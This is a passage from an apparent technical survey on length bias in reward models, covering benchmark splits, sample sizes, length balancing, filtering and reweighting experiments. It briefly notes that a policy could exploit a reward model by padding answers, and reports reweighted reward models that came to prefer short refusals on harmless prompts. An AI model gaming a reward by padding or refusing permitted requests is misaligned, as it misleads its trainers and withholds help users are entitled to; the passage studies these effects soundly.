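Lambert and colleagues also plot the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses for every subset, but they don't report accuracy by length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) provides some indirect evidence. It estimated how much length contributed to the scores that 33 reward models gave, and subtracted that amount. Depending on the variant, only four or five models did worse on RewardBench afterwards, and the largest loss was about one point. So favouring longer responses doesn't seem to improve accuracy on RewardBench as a whole, though it does on the held-out pairs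 of most preference datasets. Correcting for length could therefore raise a model's accuracy on RewardBench and lower it on those pairs.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one correct response against three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users, but it is neither split by length nor length-matched. Splitting it is complicated because the correct response may be longer than one incorrect response and shorter than another. One option is to group the prompts by the correct response's length rank among the four. A scorer that always picks the longest response would then get 100% in the group where the correct response is longest and 0% in the others. The groups would be small, however. The subset on following precise instructions has 160 prompts, or about 40 per group if length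 is unrelated to correctness.

Pairing each prompt's correct response with each of its three wrong ones, then splitting the pairs by length, uses the data more efficiently. The three pairs share a response, so they carry less information than three independent pairs. This method doesn't suit a sixth subset, Ties, whose prompts have several correct answers.

Overall scores on these benchmarks tend to agree. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found that RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.98 with RewardBench and 0.96 with RewardBench 2. The researchers deliberately included three poor models, which widens the range of scores and inflates the correlations. Still, the agreement suggests that the overall RM-Bench score mostly measures general ability, so its information about length is in the scores for the individual splits.

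### How many pairs each half needs

Splitting a test set makes every estimate less certain, because each half has fewer pairs. The standard error is at most 50/√n percentage points, as for the longer-wins rate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. These are the margins when accuracy is near 50%, where they are widest:

| Pairs in each half | Margin on one half | Margin on the gap between halves |
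|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 250 | ±6.2 | ±8.8 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±4.4 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±3.1 |

With 100 pairs per half, only a severe bias will show. Each half needs about 400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the halves, and about 1,600 for a 5-point gap. Every group the developer wants to measure separately needs this many pairs, so splitting further by length difference or prompt type multiplies the total. A reasonable plan is to collect at least 500 pairs in each half and treat results from smaller groups as hints about where to collect more.

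Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs when both are scored on the same ones, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that, on 500 pairs where the chosen response is the shorter one, a new model corrects 60 of the old model's mistakes and makes 30 new ones. Its accuracy is 6 points higher, with a margin of about ±3.7 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate samples would widen the margin to about ±6 points and make the improvement look doubtful.

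Pairs that share a prompt or a response aren't independent, and counting them as if they were makes the intervals too narrow. The bootstrap handles this well. It draws many new samples from the test set with replacement, recalculates the accuracy each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, drew 10,000 such samples in their tests for social bias, and where several comparisons came from the same sentence template they resampled them together. On RM-Bench, the equivalent is to resample whole prompts and keep all nine comparisons for each. For Hard chat, with three comparisons on each of 129 prompts, the margin near 50% lies between ±5 points, if the three were independent, and almost ±9, if they always agreed. (Liu and colleagues also give the number of chat prompts as 183, which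 would narrow it somewhat.)

These intervals don't include the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained each reward model five times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of Hard accuracy was 1.2 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 for the reweighted one. A 3-point gain from a single run could therefore be due to chance, however large the test set is.

A test set is also no longer an independent check once developers have used it to guide the remedy. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench losses to choose their training weights, so they also report results on RewardBench 2. Developers who expect to try several remedies should keep part of the length-split test set unused until they have chosen one.

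### What equal accuracy does not prove

A reward model that is equally accurate on the longer-chosen and shorter-chosen halves may still be biased, because opposite length biases on different kinds of prompt can cancel. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of explanation and factual pairs, with the same longer-wins rate for both. If the model gets 85% of the explanation pairs right when the longer response was chosen and 45% when the shorter one was, and the figures are reversed for the factual pairs, it gets 65% on each half of the full test set despite strongly favoring longer explanations and shorter factual answers. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that a model is good, since random guessing gets 50% on both halves.

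Ghazaryan and Dönmez found this kind of cancellation in social bias. The leading reward models they examined tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favoured them for gender and profession, so some overall bias scores were near zero. Repeating the length split for each type of prompt guards against the same problem.

Equal accuracy isn't always the right target either, because the annotators who labelled the test pairs may have been biased. For example, the longer response might be better in 50 of 100 pairs. The annotators label those 50 correctly but wrongly choose the longer response in 10 of the other 50. The test set then has 60 longer-chosen pairs and 40 shorter-chosen ones. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 50 of the 60 longer-chosen labels, or 83%, and with all 40 shorter-chosen ones. Tuning that judge until its accuracy was equal on both groups would make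 it worse. Tests with verifiable answers, such as the code and mathematics in RM-Bench, avoid this problem because the correct response doesn't depend on an annotator's taste.

Accuracy also measures only which response scored higher, while policy training depends on how much higher. A reward model might rank every correct answer above every wrong one and still score a padded correct answer much higher than a concise one. Test pairs of one right and one wrong answer cannot detect this, but a policy could exploit it by padding answers that were already correct.

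The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 could be adapted to test for length bias. Each of its 102 prompts, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, has many correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the margin between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A version for length would use one correct answer written at several lengths, along with some wrong answers, and check that the score varies less with length than with correctness.

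## Balancing by removing pairs, and what it costs

The simplest way to balance preference data is to discard some of it. Wherever the longer response wins more often than it loses, the developer randomly removes pairs that the longer response won until its wins and losses are equal. This requires no new annotation or changes to the training code. But it shrinks the dataset, and in most of the experiments below it lowered the reward model's measured accuracy. It can also leave much of the length bias in place, or produce a reward model that prefers short answers.

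### The procedure

The steps apply to the training pairs only, so that the old and new reward models face the same test set:

1. Measure the length gap of every pair in tokens.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by length gap, such as 1–10 tokens, 11–20 tokens and so on.
3. In each bin, count how often the longer response won and how often it lost.
4. Keep every pair on the smaller side, plus a random sample of the same size from the larger side.
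5. Put the bins back together and repeat the audit, including the breakdown by data source and type of prompt.

Pairs of equal length have no longer response, so they can all stay.

Singhal and colleagues used bins of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they kept only a sample of the first group, equal in size to the second. Hou and colleagues call their version "Bucket-Based Length Balancing" and applied it to the 221,866 human preference comparisons for ChatGLM, a working chatbot. They recommend narrow buckets but don't give the width they used. They also don't report a reward model trained without the balancing, so their paper doesn't show how much the method achieved.

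Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a softer version with only two groups. One holds the pairs whose chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and the other holds the rest. If f₊ and f₋ are the shares of the data in these groups, the share of the training sample that comes from the first group is:

e^(f₊/τ) / (e^(f₊/τ) + e^(f₋/τ))

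The temperature τ controls how far the sample moves towards an even split. If the first group holds 60% of the data, a temperature of 1 reduces its share to 55%, and a temperature of 5 reduces it to 51%. A temperature of about 0.5 leaves the share at 60%, and lower temperatures make the imbalance worse, with the first group supplying 88% of the sample at 0.1. Anyone who uses this formula should therefore check the resulting split before training.

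Temperature-based sampling doesn't account for the size of the length gap. In the 1,400-pair example from the audit, the longer response won exactly half the pairs overall but two-thirds of those with large gaps. The method would change nothing there because the two groups are already equal. However, a developer who already plans to use only a fraction of a large dataset can balance it this way without training on fewer pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on only 30% of the available pairs, and an even split of that sample needs pairs equal to just 15% of the full dataset from each group.

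It is unclear how much the sampling contributed in their experiments. Their reward models are used only to select preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on those pairs. One ablation replaced the balanced sample with a random one and also removed a length penalty from the reward model's loss. The selected pairs then leaned heavily towards long chosen responses, and the final policy got worse, but either change could have been responsible. Another experiment removed only the penalty, apparently keeping the balanced sampling. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers with GPT-4's, fell from 13.8% to 11.7% for one dataset and from 7.6% to 6.9% for another, so the penalty seems to help even when the sample is balanced. No run kept the penalty but dropped the balanced sampling, so the sampling's own effect can't be isolated.

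### How many pairs survive

Bin-based balancing keeps two pairs for every pair on the smaller side of a bin. Leaving aside pairs of equal length:

retained share = 2 × (sum of the smaller sides over all bins) / (number of pairs)

In the 1,400-pair example, the longer response won 300 of the small-gap pairs and lost 500, and it won 400 of the large-gap pairs and lost 200. Balancing cuts the larger side of each group to the size of the smaller side, which leaves 600 small-gap pairs and 400 large-gap pairs. That keeps 1,000 pairs, or 71%.

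With a single bin for all gap sizes, the two sides would be 700 and 700, and every pair would survive. Splitting a bin can never increase the number kept. If the longer response wins a₁ and a₂ pairs in two narrow bins and loses b₁ and b₂, then:

min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) ≤ min(a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂)

Each term on the left side is at most the matching a and at most the matching b, so the left side can't exceed a₁ + a₂ or b₁ + b₂. The two sides are equal when the longer response is preferred more often in both narrow bins or less often in both. Splitting a bin loses pairs only when the longer response is preferred more often in one narrow bin and less often in the other, as in the example.

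If the longer response wins a share w of all pairs, and w is above one half, balancing can therefore keep at most 2 × (1 − w) of them. The limit is 89% for WebGPT, 81% for Stack and 74% for RLCD.

Narrow bins also lose pairs to chance. Even if the longer response has exactly a 50% chance of winning, a bin rarely has equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, and balancing discards the surplus. On average this removes about 2.5% of the pairs in a bin of 1,000, 8% in a bin of 100 and 25% in a bin of 10. A bin with one pair always loses it. Large length gaps are usually rare, so their bins hold the fewest pairs, yet those gaps matter most once a policy starts writing longer answers. If balancing removes nearly all the pairs with gaps above 300 tokens, the reward model has to extrapolate to those gaps from smaller ones. Using wider bins at large gaps, or bins that each hold the same number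 of pairs, reduces this loss but balances length less tightly.

### Accuracy and length correlation after balancing

Singhal and colleagues compared reward models trained on the original and balanced versions of their three datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original → balanced | Accuracy of always picking the longer response | Length-reward correlation, original → balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 55.7% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
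| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 59.6% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 63.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

Balancing eliminated the positive correlation on WebGPT and Stack but barely changed it on RLCD. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three. The WebGPT test set has about 1,600 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the balanced WebGPT model was hardly distinguishable from guessing. On Stack, however, the balanced model still got 61.9% of pairs right without favouring longer responses, which Singhal and colleagues take as a sign that reward models can learn features independent of length.

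Some of the lost accuracy may come from the test sets. Singhal and colleagues describe balancing only the training data, and they used the same test sets throughout. If the longer response wins as often in those test sets as in the training data, the original models gained accuracy just by favoring longer responses. This gain would be largest if a model judged every pair correctly where people chose the longer response. For the original WebGPT model, which was 61.5% accurate overall, that would mean 13% accuracy on the other pairs and a gain of 5.0 points from the imbalance. The maximum gain is 7.1 points for both Stack and RLCD.

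On Stack, the imbalance could in principle account for most of the 8.1-point fall. On WebGPT, it leaves at least 3.9 points unexplained unless the balanced model strongly favoured short answers, which is unlikely given the correlation of −0.13. On RLCD, the balanced model still scored longer responses higher, so it presumably still gained accuracy from the imbalance, and most of the 6.9-point fall probably has another cause.

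One possible cause is the loss of training data, since balancing removed at least 26% of the RLCD pairs. A developer could test this by training another reward model on a random subset of the original data, the same size as the balanced set. Singhal and colleagues' experiments don't include this control. Their closest comparison is a reward model trained on about half the data, which also lost accuracy, but they selected that half using an earlier reward model's confidence on each pair. The control would have taken little compute, since their reward models trained on two GPUs in about one hour on WebGPT, three on RLCD and six on Stack.

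Zhang and colleagues did train on random subsets, though for DPO and not for a reward model. A Llama policy trained on a random 30% of UltraFeedback's roughly 63,000 pairs had a win rate of 14.7%, against 15.2% with all of them. With a random half of HelpSteer's roughly 18,000 pairs, the win rate was 5.53%, against 5.55% with the full dataset. Preference data seems to contain a lot of redundancy, at least for DPO, which makes it less likely that removing a tenth to a quarter of the pairs could by itself lower a reward model's score by 7 to 9 points.

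Bu and colleagues repeated the balancing as a baseline for their own method, again with bins of 10 tokens. Their main experiment used WebGPT with Vicuna-7B as the base model. They also tried other base models, and ran what they call out-of-distribution tests on Stack and on RM-static, a large subset of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. Their correlation is a rank correlation between length and reward, so it isn't directly comparable with the one above:

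| Experiment | Accuracy, original → balanced | Correlation, original → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 62.2% → 59.1% | 0.51 → −0.11 |
| Vicuna-13B as the base model | 63.3% → 57.6% | 0.27 → −0.04 |
| Llama-3-8B as the base model | 64.5% → 61.0% | 0.44 → 0.12 |
| Test on Stack | 60.7% → 54.2% | 0.36 → −0.05 |
| Test on RM-static | 63.4% → 63.3% | 0.66 → 0.32 |

The cost varies from almost nothing to 6.5 points. These experiments also lack a random subset of equal size, but for the main one Bu and colleagues report the error rate separately for pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. Converted to accuracy, with the plain average added, the results are:

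| Reward model | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | All pairs | Plain average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80.6% | 35.8% | 62.2% | 58.2% |
| Balanced data | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.1% | 59.2% |

Judging by the original model's figures, the longer response wins about 59% of the test pairs. When the two groups count equally, the loss of 3.2 points becomes a gain of one point. The apparent loss in this experiment therefore comes from the test set, and the results show no sign that balancing made the model worse at judging content. By contrast, Singhal and colleagues saw a near-collapse on the same dataset, WebGPT, with a different base model. The damage evidently depends on the base model or the training set-up, so a single run of either kind is weak evidence of what another developer should expect.

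Results differ again when the test pairs come from a different source than the training pairs. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, tested a length-debiasing step on preferences labelled by GPT-4o. The step raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.2% to 86.5% and the overall score on the study's own Chinese benchmark from 0.549 to 0.571. A preference for length that GPT-4o put into the training labels does not help on tests labelled by other sources, so removing it can raise the score.

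### How balancing shifts the scores

A standard statistical result from case-control studies in epidemiology predicts what a reward model should learn from balanced data. To study a rare disease, researchers recruit about as many sick people as healthy ones, so the disease is far more common in the study than in the population. A logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, will then overestimate everyone's log-odds of being ill by the same known amount, which the researchers can subtract. Fithian and Hastie (2014) derive this in *Local case-control sampling* and point out that it still holds when selection depends on a person's characteristics as well as on the outcome.

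Length balancing is selection of this kind. The outcome is whether the longer response won, and the characteristic is the length gap. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, so the log-odds that the longer response wins is simply r_longer − r_shorter. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds among the pairs that survive:

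log-odds after balancing = log-odds before + log [P(kept if the longer response won) / P(kept if it lost)]

Let w be the longer-wins rate in a bin, and suppose it is above one half. Balancing keeps all the losses and a share (1 − w)/w of the wins, so the last term is log((1 − w)/w). The same expression results when w is below one half and balancing discards losses instead. Therefore:

(r_longer − r_shorter) after balancing = (r_longer − r_shorter) before − log(w/(1 − w))

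For every comparison, balancing takes the log-odds that the longer response wins and subtracts the overall log-odds that longer responses win at that length gap. Where longer responses win 67% of the time, balancing discards half of their wins, which subtracts log 2, or about 0.69. Epidemiologists would add the 0.69 back, because they want to describe the original population. Length balancing deliberately skips this step, because the shift corrects the length bias.

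Whether the shift is the right size depends on why the longer response wins. In these constructed cases, the last two columns give the chance that the longer of two equally good answers wins:

| Why the longer response wins | Longer-wins rate | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators favour length, and the two answers are always equally good | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Annotators favour length just as much, but one answer is always much better | 57% | 67% | 60% |
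| Annotators ignore length, but longer answers are better more often | 67% | 50% | 33% |

In the first row, balancing removes the bias exactly. In the last row, there was no bias to remove, so balancing over-corrects and creates a bias against longer answers. Two equally good answers had equal chances of being preferred before balancing, but afterward the longer one has only a 33% chance.

The middle row shows why balancing removes even a pure bias only approximately. Suppose that in half the pairs the longer answer is better by 2 points of reward, enough to win 88% of the time with unbiased annotators, and in the other half it is worse by 2 points. The annotators' bias adds 0.69 to the longer answer's reward in every pair. The longer answer then wins 94% of the time in the first half and 21% in the second, or 57% overall. Balancing subtracts the log-odds of that overall rate, 0.30, so 0.39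 of the bias stays in the data. The longer-wins rate understates the bias because a small advantage rarely changes the result of a lopsided comparison. This may be part of why reward models trained on mildly imbalanced datasets depended so heavily on length.

Real data probably combine all three cases. Bu and colleagues' balanced model over-corrected somewhat, since it was 7 points more accurate when people had chosen the shorter response. Their own method, which learns from the prompt how much length should count, averaged 61.5% accuracy across the two groups, against 59.2% for balancing. Fein and colleagues set a target that avoids the problem in principle. They want length to make no difference to reward between equally correct answers, but they allow reward to be related to length overall. Balancing can't aim for that target directly, because it uses only lengths and labels.

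A developer who suspects that only part of the imbalance is bias can balance partway. If the longer response wins a share w of the pairs in a bin, and the developer discards some of those pairs until the share falls to t, the shift is the log-odds of w minus the log-odds of t, and the bin keeps (1 − w)/(1 − t) of its pairs. Reducing the share from 67% to 59% gives half the shift of full balancing and keeps about 80% of the pairs instead of about two-thirds. Temperature-based sampling has a similar effect on the dataset as a whole. Choosing t requires a judgment about how often the longer answers deserved to win, which the developer can't make from the preference labels alone.

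All of this assumes that the reward model can represent the shifted log-odds, which is only roughly true. Fithian and Hastie show what can go wrong otherwise with an invented example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else, but the regression allows only one effect for both groups. The estimated effect of oatmeal is to multiply the odds of disease by about 4 when the regression is fitted to the whole population, but to cut them by more than half when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, because the sampling changes which group most influences the fit. A reward model is much more flexible than this regression, but it faces a similar constraint because it scores each response separately. If it adds a bonus that depends only on length, the bonus for 300 tokens over 100 must equal the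 bonus for 200 over 100 plus the bonus for 300 over 200. In MultiPref, the preference for longer responses levels off at large gaps, and no such bonus can match that curve exactly.

### Why length bias can survive

The balanced RLCD model had a length-reward correlation of 0.62, hardly lower than before. One possible explanation is that when one response in a pair is much better than the other, the longer-wins rate understates the influence of length, so balancing corrects too little. RLCD's rejected responses are worse by design, so the quality differences are probably large, and the original reward model judged 80% of the pairs correctly.

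Bin width may also have mattered. Responses average 45 tokens in RLCD, 169 in WebGPT and 236 in Stack, so a 10-token bin is about 4% of the average response length in Stack but 22% in RLCD. If the longer response mostly loses when it is 2 tokens longer and mostly wins when it is 9 tokens longer, a bin that covers both can look balanced. Using narrower bins for short responses would test this.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in how reward models learn. Their models made little progress on most pairs, and their strong predictions followed length whether they were right or wrong. When they grouped the pairs by the model's average confidence (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's), the longer-wins rate rose almost linearly with confidence.

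Length bias can survive balancing if a small number of easy pairs dominates training, as they suspect. Balancing makes the two sides of a bin equal in number, but not equally easy to learn from. Suppose the long winning answers all win because they are full of relevant detail, while the short winning answers win for many subtle reasons. The model will quickly learn to reward detail and may never learn the subtler reasons. It will then keep scoring longer answers higher even though they win only half of its training pairs.

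Two further experiments on RLCD suggest that the pattern is hard to remove. When the researchers removed the middle pairs and trained on the rest, the distribution of confidence kept its shape. They took this to mean that models tend to learn the length correlation even from that small remainder. When they removed the easiest pairs instead, confidence fell sharply towards zero and the plot resembled the one for WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias. Removing the easy pairs therefore didn't help the model learn from the hard ones. However, the published plots don't include a reward model trained on balanced data, so the link between easy pairs and the RLCD result remains a hypothesis.

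The correlation of 0.62 could also arise without a length bias in the reward model. It describes newly generated responses, and balancing the training pairs does not balance those. If a model's longer answers to dialogue prompts tend to be more helpful, a reward model that judged only helpfulness would still give them higher scores. The correlation of 0.32 that remained on RM-static after balancing also fits this explanation, since RM-static and RLCD both draw their prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. Splitting the RLCD test set by length would help distinguish the explanations.

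## Filtering, reweighting and curating individual pairs

Length balancing discards pairs at random, so it is as likely to remove an informative pair as an uninformative one. After balancing, the RLCD reward model still had a length-reward correlation of 0.62, perhaps because a small number of easy pairs dominated training. Developers can instead handle pairs individually by dropping those with large length gaps, dropping those that were easy for an earlier reward model, giving each pair its own weight in the loss, or rechecking the labels. However, a rule based only on length can remove pairs in which the longer answer was better.

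### Capping the length gap

The simplest filter discards every pair whose length gap exceeds a limit, such as 100 tokens. Pairs with large gaps have the most influence on how much reward a model gives for each extra token. If a model scores length alone and starts with no preference, the gradient on its reward per token is ten times as large for a pair with a 200-token gap as for a pair with a 20-token gap.

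Capping the length gap can leave the remaining pairs unbalanced. In the constructed dataset of 1,400 pairs, a cap of 100 tokens leaves only the 800 pairs with 20-token gaps, and the longer response wins 37.5% of those. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per token would, if trained on these pairs, subtract about 0.026 per token. It would give a response 200 tokens longer than the other less than a 1% chance of being preferred, although the longer response won two-thirds of such pairs before the cap. A real reward model is more flexible, but the capped data contain no pairs with large gaps to correct its errors on them.

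In real data, the remaining imbalance may well favour longer responses. In MultiPref, the longer response won about 65% of judgments even when it had only 1.25 to 1.5 times as many words as the other. A tight cap can also discard most of the data. In the Skywork data, a limit of 30 words would keep only 23% of the pairs.

A cap on the length gap within a pair should apply whether the longer or the shorter response won. According to counts by Wang and colleagues, the chosen response has more than twice as many words as the rejected one in at least 12,265 of the 74,508 Skywork pairs, or 16%. If a one-sided cap dropped only those pairs, the shorter response would win every remaining comparison with so large a gap, and a reward model could lower its loss by penalising length heavily. Even with a two-sided cap, the developer still has to balance the remaining pairs.

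### Dropping pairs that length already predicts

A related filter trains a predictor that uses only the lengths of the two responses, such as a logistic regression on the length gap. The developer drops the pairs for which it confidently predicts the preferred response and is correct, on the theory that a reward model would learn little from them beyond length.

The threshold is hard to set because length alone rarely gives a confident prediction. In MultiPref, the longer response won about 74% of judgments even at the largest length gaps, so a 90% threshold would probably remove nothing. A 70% threshold would remove far too much. If the longer response won 740 of 1,000 such pairs, this threshold would drop all 740 and keep only the 260 that the longer response lost.

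Keeping a random 260 of the 740 fixes this. The filter then amounts to length balancing with a smooth curve instead of bins, which loses less data to chance than narrow bins do. It can also over-correct in the same way.

### Keeping the pairs a reward model finds hard

Singhal and colleagues tried a filter that doesn't use length directly. They trained a new reward model on about half the data, selected by an earlier model's confidence in each pair. They measured confidence as the average margin by which the earlier model scored the chosen response above the rejected one after its first pass through the training data. They hoped that removing easy pairs would force the new model to learn something other than length.

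The published selection rule cannot be applied as written. It keeps only pairs whose confidence is below one threshold and above a second, higher one, which is impossible. The accompanying text says that the reported model was trained on low-confidence examples, which suggests that the intended rule keeps a middle band and removes both extremes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original → truncated | Length-reward correlation, original → truncated |
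|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 58.8% | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Stack | 70% → 59.5% | 0.55 → 0.31 |
| RLCD | 80% → 77.2% | 0.67 → 0.57 |

Truncation lowered the correlation on every dataset, but on WebGPT and Stack it did so much less than balancing. On Stack it also reduced accuracy by more than 10 points, leaving the reward model no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. On RLCD, truncation did slightly better than balancing on both measures, though the correlation stayed high.

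The policies trained against these reward models did not improve on the standard PPO policy either, winning 44% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and 50% on RLCD.

One likely reason for the weak effect is that truncation removes evidence both for and against relying on length. The earlier model's confident predictions followed length, so keeping only a middle band removes both the easy pairs that the longer response won and the pairs the model got confidently wrong, which are the best evidence in the data against relying on length. The band also keeps many pairs with no clear winner, which any reward model would struggle to learn from.

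### Weighting pairs in the loss

Filtering either keeps a pair or drops it. Weighting is more gradual, because each pair j gets a weight ρ_j that multiplies its term in the loss:

weighted loss = Σ ρ_j × loss_j / Σ ρ_j

A developer can balance length without discarding any pairs by reweighting them. If the longer response wins a share w of the pairs in a bin, and w is above one half, giving those wins a weight of (1 − w)/w makes their total weight equal to that of the shorter responses' wins. In theory, this shifts the reward model's scores by the same amount as removing pairs at random, so it carries the same risk of over-correction.

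Reweighting has the advantage that every pair still contributes. By a common approximation, pairs with weights ρ hold as much information as (Σρ)² / Σρ² equally weighted pairs. In the 1,400-pair example, that is about 1,280 pairs when balancing by weight, compared with the 1,000 left after removing pairs.

However, weights can lose their effect in a network large enough to fit all its training data. Once a reward model scores every chosen response above the rejected one, it can push the loss on all the pairs towards zero by increasing the differences between scores, whatever the pairs' positive weights. If a linear model can rank all its training pairs correctly and is trained by gradient descent for long enough, it ends up ranking responses the same way with any set of positive weights. Removing a pair still matters, because the model no longer has to fit it. Reward model training usually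 stops well before this point, so weights can still have a large effect. Singhal and colleagues trained their reward models for one or two passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues for one. A developer who trains for many passes would be safer removing pairs than reweighting them.

### Weights from each pair's measured effect

Length is only a rough guide to which pairs cause the bias. Wang and colleagues instead estimated how each training pair affects a reward model's performance on RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the stylistic advantage in the Easy comparisons and the disadvantage in the Hard ones. They used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and the 74,508 Skywork pairs. Their method, called patterning, has five steps:

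1. Train a reward model on the original data in the usual way.
2. Generate several hundred slightly altered copies by continuing training with added noise, while holding the parameters close to where they started.
3. For every copy, estimate its loss on each training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
4. Calculate how these losses vary together. If copies with a lower loss on some pair also tend to have a lower loss on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy.
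5. Choose the desired changes in the three benchmark losses, solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce them, and retrain.

Their main experiment aimed to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and lower the Normal loss by half as much. The Easy loss has to rise because a model that stops relying on style gives up the accuracy that style was providing in the Easy case.

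The resulting weights averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.56, and about 5% were negative. For the pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. If the model already scores the originally chosen response 2 points higher, swapping produces a gradient about seven times as large as keeping the negative weight would. The researchers describe the swap as a heuristic and say they are still looking for a more principled treatment.

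Averaged over five training runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. RewardBench 2, which uses different prompts, fell by 1.4 points, from 77.4% to 76.0%. The averages hide large differences between types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
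| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Overall | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

On chat, the result was close to ideal because the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy disappeared without lowering Normal accuracy. On code, the same weights had almost no effect, and a gap of 44 points remained. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, the model became much worse at preferring a helpful answer to a short refusal.

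### How much of the effect is length

The more words the chosen response had relative to the rejected one, the lower the pair's weight tended to be, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length differences account for about 5% of the variation in the weights. Lists and headings also went with lower weights, but that relationship nearly vanished among pairs of similar length, so formatting had almost no effect on the weights apart from its link with length.

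To see whether length alone would have been enough, Wang and colleagues tried weights that depended only on the difference in word counts. These are the results of single training runs:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

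Weighting pairs by length alone reversed the bias. The reward model was then 26 points more accurate when the correct answer had the plainer, usually shorter style than when it had the richer style, and its RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points.

The version tested was extreme, so this isn't a fair trial of length weighting in general. The weighting applied only to pairs whose difference in word counts was within one standard deviation of the average. In that range, the published formula gives weights from about 3.4, where the chosen response was relatively short, down to −1.5, where it was relatively long. The weight turns negative at only 0.4 standard deviations above the average. If the researchers handled negative weights as they did in the main method, they reversed the labels of a large group of pairs just because the chosen response was moderately longer. They didn't tune the strength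 of the weighting, and they acknowledge that a gentler setting might find a stable trade-off. Crude length weighting can therefore over-correct badly, but a weight of (1 − w)/w is never negative and would be much milder.

### Long answers and short refusals

Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage on harmless prompts that sound alarming to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data. In each pair, the rejected response is a refusal, while the chosen one is not and has more than twice as many words. For example, one prompt asks for a passage of fiction in which two characters in the wilderness quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response is the passage, and the rejected one is a refusal to describe how to smother a campfire.

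Nearly all these pairs come from the harmless prompts in WildGuard, a safety dataset. The chosen response is longer because it is better: it does what the user asked, while the rejected response is a refusal, which takes only a sentence or two.

The pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall. 27% of them had negative weights, so the retrained model learned to prefer the refusal in those pairs. When the chosen response was more than twice as long but the rejected one wasn't a refusal, the average weight was 0.56. By that comparison, length accounts for about 60% of the drop from the overall average.

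To test the diagnosis, the researchers reset the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and retrained. On harmless but alarming prompts, Easy accuracy now fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and Normal accuracy by 4.5 instead of 16.8. The overall gain on Hard rose slightly, to 14.6 points, so resetting the weights didn't weaken the correction.

Other length-based methods would affect the same pairs. A one-sided cap at twice the length would delete all of them. Bin-based balancing would delete some wherever the longer response usually wins, regardless of the prompt. A developer can avoid this by searching for refusals before filtering and either leaving those pairs alone or balancing them separately. The search can be as simple as matching common refusal phrases, which is how the researchers found theirs.

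A more detailed target also avoided the problem. Wang and colleagues divided RM-Bench into five types of prompt with three levels of difficulty each and set a target for all fifteen parts. They also tried a milder version of the original three-part target. These are the average changes over five training runs, in percentage points:

| Weights | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part target | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
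| Three-part target, refusal pairs reset to 1 | −10.9 | +14.6 | −1.4 |
| Milder three-part target | −6.8 | +9.2 | −0.2 |
| Fifteen-part target | −5.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |

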